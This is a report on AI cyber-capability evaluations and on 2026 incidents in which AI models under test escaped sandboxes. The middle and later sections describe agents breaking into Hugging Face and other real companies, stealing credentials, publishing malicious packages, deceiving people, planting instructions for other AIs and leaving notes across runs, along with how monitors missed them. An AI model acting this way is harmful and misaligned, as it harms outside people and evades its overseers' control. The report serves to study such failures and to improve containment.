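A reader can trust a score only if the report gives how many flags were correct, how many of those were obtained by cheating, and how the evaluator scored them. The report also has to state the rules in the prompt, what the model could reach on the network, and how many tasks have a confirmed solution. It should count the failures caused by refusals, blocked requests and broken tools, and describe any check for sandbagging. It should also state who or what read the transcripts, how many people checked, and what they found among the runs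 the grader had cleared.

Publishing some of the transcripts is better still. When users of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, discovered that agents could see future versions of the code they were repairing, they could use the public logs to identify which results this had affected.

A report can cover all of this briefly. Suppose the ferry company's evaluator has built 50 such tasks and run a model five times on each. The evaluator reports that 46 tasks have a confirmed solution and that 140 of the 250 runs produced the right flag. An AI grader found that 20 of those 140 runs had copied the flag. Two people read 40 of the other 120 and found one more copied flag, which leaves 119 clean successes.

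These figures give a raw score of 56%, a clean score of 48%, and a clean score of 52% on tasks known to be solvable. One miss in 40 suggests about two more among the 80 successes that nobody read, but the Wilson interval extends to about ten, which would lower the clean score to 44%. The evaluator could find the actual number of misses by reading those 80.

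## Comparing results from different evaluators

Two evaluators can check their transcripts carefully and still publish different scores for the same model. The difference is informative only if they ran the same tasks on the same version, with similar tools, budgets and safeguards, and counted successes the same way. Published results rarely meet all these conditions.

The way evaluators count successes can by itself make a large difference to a model's reported results. Epoch AI, a research institute that pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks in June 2026, notes that OpenAI reports whether a model solves each of its cyber ranges at least once in 16 attempts. AISI instead reports how many attempts succeed. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts would therefore score about 30% by AISI's method but almost certainly pass by OpenAI's.

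Evaluators can also disagree about what counts as success. ExploitGym accepts a solution only if an AI judge finds that the model used the flaw named in the task, whereas OpenAI's scorer in July 2026 checked only the flag. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that probably 60–70% of the 898 tasks, or about 630 at most, were solvable, but OpenAI's models had collected flags on 700. The looser scoring may explain the excess, and it means scores from the two sources are not comparable.

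Scores from the same evaluator can change between reports. In its first post on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI gave the model 73% on expert CTF tasks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of offensive AI, cites AISI figures from 30 April of 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. Taking each model's score from the post that announced it puts Mythos Preview first, but the later post puts GPT-5.5 first. Mythos Preview's score changed by 4.4 percentage points, more than the gap between the models in either comparison, so these figures cannot show which model performs better.

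### Two accounts of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic and AISI both published cyber results for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

| | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Cybench (35 of its 40 CTF tasks); CyberGym (reproducing 1,507 known software flaws); attacks on parts of the Firefox 147 browser | CTF tasks at four levels; the ranges "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower" |
| Version | Mythos Preview; an early snapshot for outside testers | An earlier checkpoint than the one AISI reported on in May |
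| Token budget | Not stated | Up to 50 million per harder CTF attempt; 100 million per range attempt |
| Attempts | 10 per Cybench task; 1 per CyberGym task; 250 in total on Firefox | 5 per CTF task; 10 on "The Last Ones" |
| Safeguards | Not stated for the tests; the released model's classifiers monitored but did not block | Not stated |
| Results | 100% on Cybench; 83% on CyberGym | 73% on expert CTF tasks; "The Last Ones" solved in 3 of 10 attempts; "Cooling Tower" unsolved |
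| Main claim | A step change in finding and exploiting software flaws | Able to attack at least small, weakly defended networks |

The two sets of results share no tasks, so neither can confirm the other's numbers. Anthropic considered CTF tasks nearly exhausted as a test and concentrated on flaws in real software. AISI used ranges to test whether the model could carry an attack through a whole network. A model could be much better at one of these tasks than at the other.

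The number of trials can also be a misleading measure of how much evidence there is. Anthropic ran its Firefox test 250 times, from 50 different starting points, with the browser's sandbox and some other protections removed. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Anthropic reported this and repeated the test without those flaws. Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models, which is stronger evidence of general skill than the original result.

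A developer's comparison can change after publication. In April, Anthropic reported CyberGym scores of 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Epoch AI, the company later raised the Opus 4.6 score to 74%. That would cut Mythos Preview's lead from 16 points to nine, unless its score also needs correcting.

Anthropic's system card also describes tests by unnamed outside partners. An early snapshot was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, but it could not complete a cyber range based on industrial systems. AISI's post reports the same two results. If both documents describe the same runs, together they contain only one outside finding.

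Results also depend on which version of the model was tested. Epoch AI treats the newer checkpoint in AISI's May results as the version that Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April. If that is right, AISI's first post understated the capabilities of the model those partners were using. Epoch AI adds that some early comparisons also used the weaker version, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that this partly explains why some people saw little difference between Anthropic's model and GPT-5.5.

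Epoch AI's pooled index provides an outside check on Anthropic's main claim. It places the released Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The underlying benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits a known flaw, so they support only the part of the claim about exploitation.

The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. In May, reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for vulnerability searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

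### CAISI's tests of two open-weight models

Results are easier to compare when one evaluator runs every model itself. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, on science and mathematics tests, to confirm it had set the model up correctly. For the capability tests, it switched off the external safeguards on the American models and left every model's safety training in place.

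Two benchmarks measured hacking skill. ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser and awards points for how far a model gets towards full control. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

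GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is far too large for chance to explain.

CAISI and AISI count tokens differently, so CAISI's budgets, which look small beside AISI's, are not directly comparable. CAISI allows one million "weighted" tokens per CTF task. Text the model writes counts in full, new text it reads counts at 23%, and all the text it reads, including repeats, adds another 2%. Because an agent rereads much of its record at every step, it could read 20 million tokens in total, of which only 500,000 were new. If it also wrote 200,000 tokens, it would use 715,000 weighted tokens.

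To combine benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from the design of school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The method finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then scales them so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve it 91% of the time. GLM-5.2 scored close to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

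Giving each model a single ability score means assuming that the same tasks are hard for every model. That assumption may not hold, since Mythos Preview is far ahead of GPT-5.5 on one benchmark in the table and slightly behind on the other. The combined score is useful for following progress over time, but the separate ExploitBench results are more relevant to someone worried about browser attacks.

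Z.ai published no cyber results, so CAISI had no developer claims to check in that area. CAISI's evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, shows how much a developer's results and an outside evaluator's can differ. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own benchmarks it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

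CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so their results probably differ mainly because they used different benchmarks, and both may have measured correctly. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included non-public tests, which a developer cannot train towards.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

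UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) one week after Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July 2026. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the model's hosting limited the institutes to a few tests. The American models ran with their external safeguards off, as in CAISI's work on GLM-5.2.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not gain full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the leading American models did so in 20 on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5.

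Kimi K3 also finished that range in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 2% to 40%, but one success is enough to show that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network.

The main benefit of working together was that the institutes could test a wider range of skills. Within a week, they could show that Kimi K3 trailed on both ExploitBench, which measures skill with single flaws, and "The Last Ones", which measures the ability to carry out a long attack. Having a British co-author also makes it harder to dismiss the finding as an American agency's bias toward American products.

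The joint assessment gives only one set of results for each test, so it is not a replication. If both institutes had run ExploitBench separately, readers could see how much the score depends on who runs it. There is a hint of this in GLM-5.2's score, which was 21.4% in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint assessment, with no explanation for the change. That 2.6-point difference is small compared with the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models, but it is about a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

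The institutes did not name the American models either. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that these models averaged 76.2%. The best score in CAISI's report two weeks earlier was 57.2%, so the models or the test settings must have changed, but readers cannot tell which.

### Access and independence

| Evaluator | Access | Usual test conditions | Independence | What it publishes |
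|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every version, from training onwards | Its own choice of tasks and settings | None; it sells the model | Scores and some methods |
| AISI | By agreement with developers; open weights | Large budgets; ranges without defenders | Publicly funded, but needs developers' cooperation | Scores, budgets and attempts |
| CAISI | By agreement with developers; open weights on its own servers | One agent design and budget for all models | Publicly funded, but needs developers' cooperation | Detailed reports on Chinese models |
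| Irregular | By contract | Private tasks and ranges | Developers are its customers | Summaries; developers also publish its scores |
| Epoch AI | Mostly other evaluators' published scores | Mixed, adjusted to one scale | Separate from the testers, but relies on their figures | An index, with its sources and adjustments |

These evaluators are not fully independent of one another. The Decoder reports that AISI built its advanced CTF tasks with two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, and Irregular also works for Anthropic. If Irregular misjudges which skills matter in a real attack, AISI's and Anthropic's tests may contain the same mistake.

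A common supplier also has the advantage that several developers can run the same test. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that scores on its CyScenarioBench are comparable between companies. Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. However, these figures come from the developers' own documents.

### How far open models trail closed ones

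In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and closed models at four to seven months. AISI measures this by finding the closed model whose results the open model matches and counting the months between their release dates.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On these tasks, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

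DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older on the short tasks. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new. It was therefore more than seven months behind the leading models on that range, a gap that AISI's headline estimate does not cover.

The same token budget costs different amounts on different models. At advertised prices, a full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. For attackers who can afford to fail repeatedly, the gap in months may overstate defenders' protection. AISI also did little to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

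The July estimate also could not show how long open models would take to match the large jump of April 2026, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before that jump. AISI answered that question in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, which found Moonshot's model level with a closed model from June. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the gap was four months to the launch, or five to the release of the weights.

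*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed one new range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. The 95% intervals are 11–60% and 6–51%, so the match is loose and either model could be considerably better than the other. On a harder version of the range, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither model solved Zero Energy, so both trail OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

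According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had said that it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. AISI's result shows that the model could still complete a network attack, but this does not disprove Moonshot's claim, because such an attack also takes other skills. Running ExploitBench on the model before and after the change would test the claim directly.

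### Time horizons

The gap in months depends on how fast the leading models improve, which AISI tracks with 80% time horizons. AISI calculates these horizons from a model's success rates on short cyber tasks of different lengths. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task, it estimated a horizon of 16 minutes of a human expert's time. This estimate applies only to tasks like those in the test.

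AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which implies growth by a factor of 2.8 a year. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months, which implies a factor of 5.9.

The February estimate does not depend on any one model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. But AISI's estimate fell by about 40% in three months, so extending either curve far into the future would be unwise.

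Other groups' data also show fast growth. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, tested cyber skills with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus's horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is at a 50% success rate, so it is not directly comparable with AISI's horizons at 80%. The doubling times are easier to compare, because AISI's November estimate was eight months at both success rates.

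Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both of AISI's curves, though AISI's tasks were too short to show how far above. Mythos Preview had much less effect on the METR data, where AISI calculates that adding it shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months.

### Whether benchmarks predicted the July intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on ExploitGym. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, argues that earlier results had shown that leading models could do this with their safeguards off.

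The argument works by matching the parts of the intrusion to earlier tests. The models had to find at least three unknown flaws, turn them into working attacks and link them together. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had found unknown flaws in widely used products during Irregular's tests and had consistently taken over AISI's simulated corporate network. Leading models had also done well at writing exploits.

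The match is weakest for finding flaws. ExploitBench and ExploitGym specify which flaw the model should use, and Epoch AI wrote in June that no unsaturated benchmark measured the discovery of flaws in source code. Irregular's tests are therefore almost the only evidence for that part of the argument. Unlike a working company's network, AISI's range had no defenders and contained a planted attack route. The intrusion also involved an unreleased model more capable than Sol, so Sol's scores do not show that Sol could have carried it out alone.

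Epoch AI also made the argument after the event, when it was easy to pick out the relevant scores. A stricter test would need forecasts made in advance and a count of how often models with similar scores tried such an attack and failed. The published evidence was enough to expect that a leading model could break into some real company, but not to estimate how likely it was to succeed against a particular one.

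Epoch AI expects many more attacks of this kind if such capabilities become widely available, which is its one prediction that could still prove wrong. Since November, anyone has been able to download K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges.

None of these scores measured whether a model would attack a company without being told to, which Epoch AI treats as a separate question. AISI's study of cheating covers part of that question, but AISI published it on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the intrusion.

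In April, Anthropic reported that an early version of Mythos Preview was told during a test to escape a sandbox and notify a researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Early versions had also searched for login credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give them. Anthropic concluded that they were trying to finish their tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. This warning concerned a different company's models, but it was closer to what happened in July than any benchmark score.

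The number of intrusions to expect depends on both how often a model chooses to attack and how able it is to succeed. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests, the model tries to attack an outside system in one run out of 1,000, and half of those attempts would succeed. The developer should expect five intrusions. If every attempt succeeded, the number would rise only to ten, but if the model tried ten times as often with the same success rate, it would rise to 50. These figures assume that nothing in the test setup stops the model from reaching the outside system.

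## Keeping a test contained when safeguards are off

When an evaluator turns off a model's cyber classifiers, the test environment becomes the main protection for everyone outside it. Containing the test requires a sandbox, limits on the agent's network access, clear instructions about what the agent may attack, and monitoring that can end a run. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed tests in which agents had acted against real people or organisations, and Meta confirmed another case.

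### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, in sandboxes that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. In its first statement on the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) said agents could use the network only to install software packages, through a service the company hosted. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

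OpenAI had turned off its production classifiers. The tests also lacked two protections that customers' versions have: standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they run. OpenAI was already using monitors to read models' chains of thought on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but it did not use them on these tests.

OpenAI's technical report describes the damage agents did after reaching the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other online services, and by 19 July they had administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI reports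 no effect on its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After another alarm on 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI made fixes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet a day later.

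Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity inside its network on 19 July, and the company connected that activity to the intrusion the next day.

According to OpenAI, the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, although OpenAI had by then used what it knew about the incident to improve its monitors. It is less clear that the team would have acted on the alert, given the response on 27 June.

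### Tests in environments built by Irregular

Anthropic's three incidents took place during capture-the-flag tasks in environments Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites an unnamed source who says the connection was there to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. On either account, nobody checked that the prompt described the network correctly.

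Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Over four runs, it took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

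The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic found them on 24 July, one day into a review that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted. Anthropic had managed to reach two organisations by the end of the month, and neither had noticed the activity.

Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it later reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A random 10% sample of transcripts would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.9⁶), and a 1% sample would have had a 6% chance. The reviewing software would then still have had to detect the problem.

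In a post on tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular notified it of a similar case on 29 July. OpenAI's models had also been told, falsely, that they had no internet access, and they broke into a real website whose name matched a fictional target's. By 4 August, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

Meta's case is less well documented. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, the programmer Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving a model internet access. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, citing the BBC, reports that Irregular linked the case to the problem Anthropic had disclosed.

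Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* first reported the break-in and identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. One of Mann's unnamed sources said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. The break-in is well established, but the extent of the damage is not.

The cases at Irregular are closer to one containment failure than to several. A developer that hires a contractor depends on the contractor's network settings, so a single mistake can affect every developer that hired the same contractor.

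### AISI's test of 25 to 28 July

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers.

According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several off-limits systems. It did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Anthropic made the same point in a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI*. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly treated going beyond its scope as the only way to finish the task.

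In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent deceptive messages to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, up to three days after the activity had begun. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), drawing on AISI's technical paper, describes one outsider who suspected the code and had opened it on an isolated test machine, to which the agent briefly gained access. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

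| | OpenAI's internal tests | Anthropic's tests at Irregular | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | None, apart from installing packages through an internal service | None, by Anthropic's account | Open |
| Actual internet access | Open, after agents got past the controls | Open from the start | Open |
| What the evaluator told the model | To exploit a piece of software and retrieve a flag | To retrieve a flag; that this was a simulation with no internet access | Which networks to attack and which systems to leave alone; nothing about how to use the internet |
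| Safeguards | Classifiers, production instructions and action review off | Classifiers off; safety training in place | Classifiers off |
| Monitoring | General security alerts; no chain-of-thought monitoring | Mostly automated review of a sample of transcripts afterwards | General security alerts; nothing built to watch the runs live |
| Who noticed, and how | Hugging Face, on its own systems; OpenAI, through a security alert | Anthropic, by reviewing old transcripts | AISI, through an alert about data transfers |
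| Harm found | Compromise of production systems; theft of credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories | Break-ins at three organisations; theft of credentials; access to several hundred rows of production data | None lasting; brief access to one outsider's isolated machine |

No monitor designed to watch the test raised the alarm in any of these cases. AISI had the most open network of the three but responded fastest, and its security team acted on its first alert.

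### What AISI's counts can and cannot show

AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | 95% Wilson interval | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5–14% | 19 |

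The share of runs in which a model acted outside its scope is more useful than the number of such actions, because an agent that oversteps once may do so several times in a row. This is partly why Mythos 5 accounts for 89% of the actions. Measured by share of runs, it still looks about seven times as likely as Sol to overstep. If the runs were independent, a gap that large between two equally prone models would arise by chance only about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

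The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. Sol's single run is also affected, since OpenAI reports that Sol reused a credential that another lab's agent, presumably Mythos 5, had left in public.

AISI says that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The nine Mythos 5 runs could therefore represent anywhere from one to nine independent decisions to overstep. If there was only one, the rate would be one in 43, with a Wilson interval of 0.4% to 12%, well below the 21% in the table. This lower rate is also only an illustration, because once the first agent had left traces in public, later agents were no longer taking the same test.

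The misconfigured prompts also complicate comparisons between models. A fair comparison would require knowing how many of each model's runs had the faulty prompt and which of the two ranges they used. The counts show that Mythos 5 behaved this way under these conditions without anyone asking it to, but they do not give a rate that anyone could apply to another test, let alone to ordinary use.

Resetting the machines between attempts could not keep AISI's runs independent, because the agents had left accounts and messages on the public internet. OpenAI's agents also found a way to leave notes for one another across runs that were supposed to be separate. Leaks in containment may therefore endanger outsiders and also mean that an evaluator's results are no longer independent.

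### Whether a cyber test needs the open internet

AISI has a good reason for allowing internet access. Real attackers look things up and download tools, so an agent in a sealed sandbox may fail where a real attacker would succeed, and the test would then understate the danger. A sealed network is also less realistic, which makes it easier for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

But this argument mostly supports access to tools and information. The open internet also contains people and companies who never agreed to take part, and an evaluator has no right to test on them. AISI counted the agents' attempts to deceive real people as violations, so it had no use for a successful one. To measure a model's skill at deception, an evaluator can build simulated staff into the range or recruit volunteers.

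Open internet access can also distort the score by exposing published solutions, and CAISI had already restricted it for that reason. AISI too used detailed network controls in all its evaluations except those on cyber ranges, where open access was standard.

AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." It was unusually well placed to notice those advances because it was measuring them itself. At the growth rate it estimated in February, even a year-old judgement would have been based on models with time horizons about a sixth as long. Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network restrictions, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets once the classifiers were off. That is easier to say in hindsight, since most runs stayed within scope and AISI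 had relied on the models' training to keep them there. Still, containment in a test of a new model's capabilities should not depend on assumptions about how the model will behave.

Anthropic made a similar mistake. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, in a large security programme it began in April. Under the programme, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

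An evaluator could measure how much realism open access adds without connecting the test to the whole internet. It could run the same range twice with the same models and budget, once with a wide choice of tools already installed and once with access to a list of approved sites. If the scores are similar, opening the network further would add little. If the approved sites make a large difference, the evaluator can use the transcripts to identify which ones mattered and copy those into the sandbox.

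A narrow opening is still a risk. OpenAI had permitted only the installation of packages, and its models reached the internet regardless.

### What the evaluators changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work after completing a first phase of changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the scope of the task, and reviewed how it designs its tests. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. AISI had also promised to check that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

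Making sure a task is solvable protects outsiders as well as scores, since impossible tasks encourage cheating. But it doesn't guarantee good conduct. In some of AISI's runs, the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Before restarting, it built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox tooling. Models had used several misconfigurations, so setup errors were not limited to Irregular, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

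Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default and can connect only to the model itself. The evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the test begins, the model tries to find weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
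- The evaluator confirms that every task has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope and where the network boundary lies.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that leaves the scope.

A partner can still request internet access for an unreleased model. Anthropic will then work with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. The company says it follows the same practices itself, and it has resumed outside cyber tests on these terms. However, these commitments provide less assurance than an inspection, and neither company had noticed the failure at Irregular.

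Anthropic also wants evaluators to phrase network limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". Suppose a test's fictional target, Larkmoor Ferries, shares its name with a real company, and the sandbox is connected to the internet by mistake. An agent that believes it has no internet access has good reason to treat the real company's website as the fictional target, whereas an instruction to stay off the internet still applies after the agent discovers the connection. The evaluator should also check that the invented name does not belong to anyone.

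Instructions not to attack systems outside the test range need not interfere with a capability test, because the agent can still do anything inside the range. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that instructions can have a large effect. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and agent software from its products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This setup may also change how many tasks a model solves, so an evaluator would have to measure both effects before adopting it.

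Live monitoring can affect the score too. Suppose a model succeeds in 12 of 30 runs and the monitor stops five of the others. The success rate is 40% if those five count as failures and 48% if they are excluded. Evaluators should report both figures and what the monitor detected, because some of the stops may have been false alarms.

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym, and it later took the research model out of use. It now requires high-risk code to run on isolated virtual machines, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster. Technical controls bar high-risk work from reaching the internet directly or through another service, although some of it is allowed to use a cached copy of online material. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the internal services that sandboxes depend on. It now monitors the chain of thought in all evaluations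 that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Several layers are necessary because a sandbox often fails for a whole set of runs at once. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, the developer should expect five intrusions if nothing stops the agents. A sandbox that blocked 99% of attempts would lower the expected number to 0.05. If there is instead a 1% chance that the evaluator leaves the entire environment open, the average is the same, but there is a 99% chance of no intrusions and a 1% chance of about five. A live monitor that stops nine attempts in ten would reduce those five to an average of 0.5, unless the failure that opened the sandbox also disabled the monitor.

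The new measures would have been more effective in some of the three cases than in others. Checking the connection before each evaluation would very probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, where the fault was simple and present from the start. Limits on outgoing traffic would have stopped most of what AISI's agents did. OpenAI's case is harder, because the company had already tested its sandbox and the agents got past it through flaws that nobody knew about. Another check of the settings would not have revealed those flaws.

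In a case like that, containment depends on noticing the agents' activity and stopping it quickly. OpenAI's most severe alerts now go to staff at any hour, and those staff can end the test themselves. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have needed evidence that nothing was wrong to let the run continue, instead of merely seeing no need to stop it. The company is also building a system to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert.

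## Finding out why a model misbehaved

Monitoring can stop a run when an agent goes out of bounds, but it does not explain why the agent did so, and the right fix depends on the reason. A model that mistook real systems for simulated ones needs better information, while one that thought it had permission needs a clearer statement of scope. If the model was so set on finishing its task that it would have found a justification either way, neither fix is reliable and the fault probably lies in its training. In its August paper on its own incident, quoted by Willison, AISI said it was uncertain "to what extent the model recognised it was taking actions against real people".

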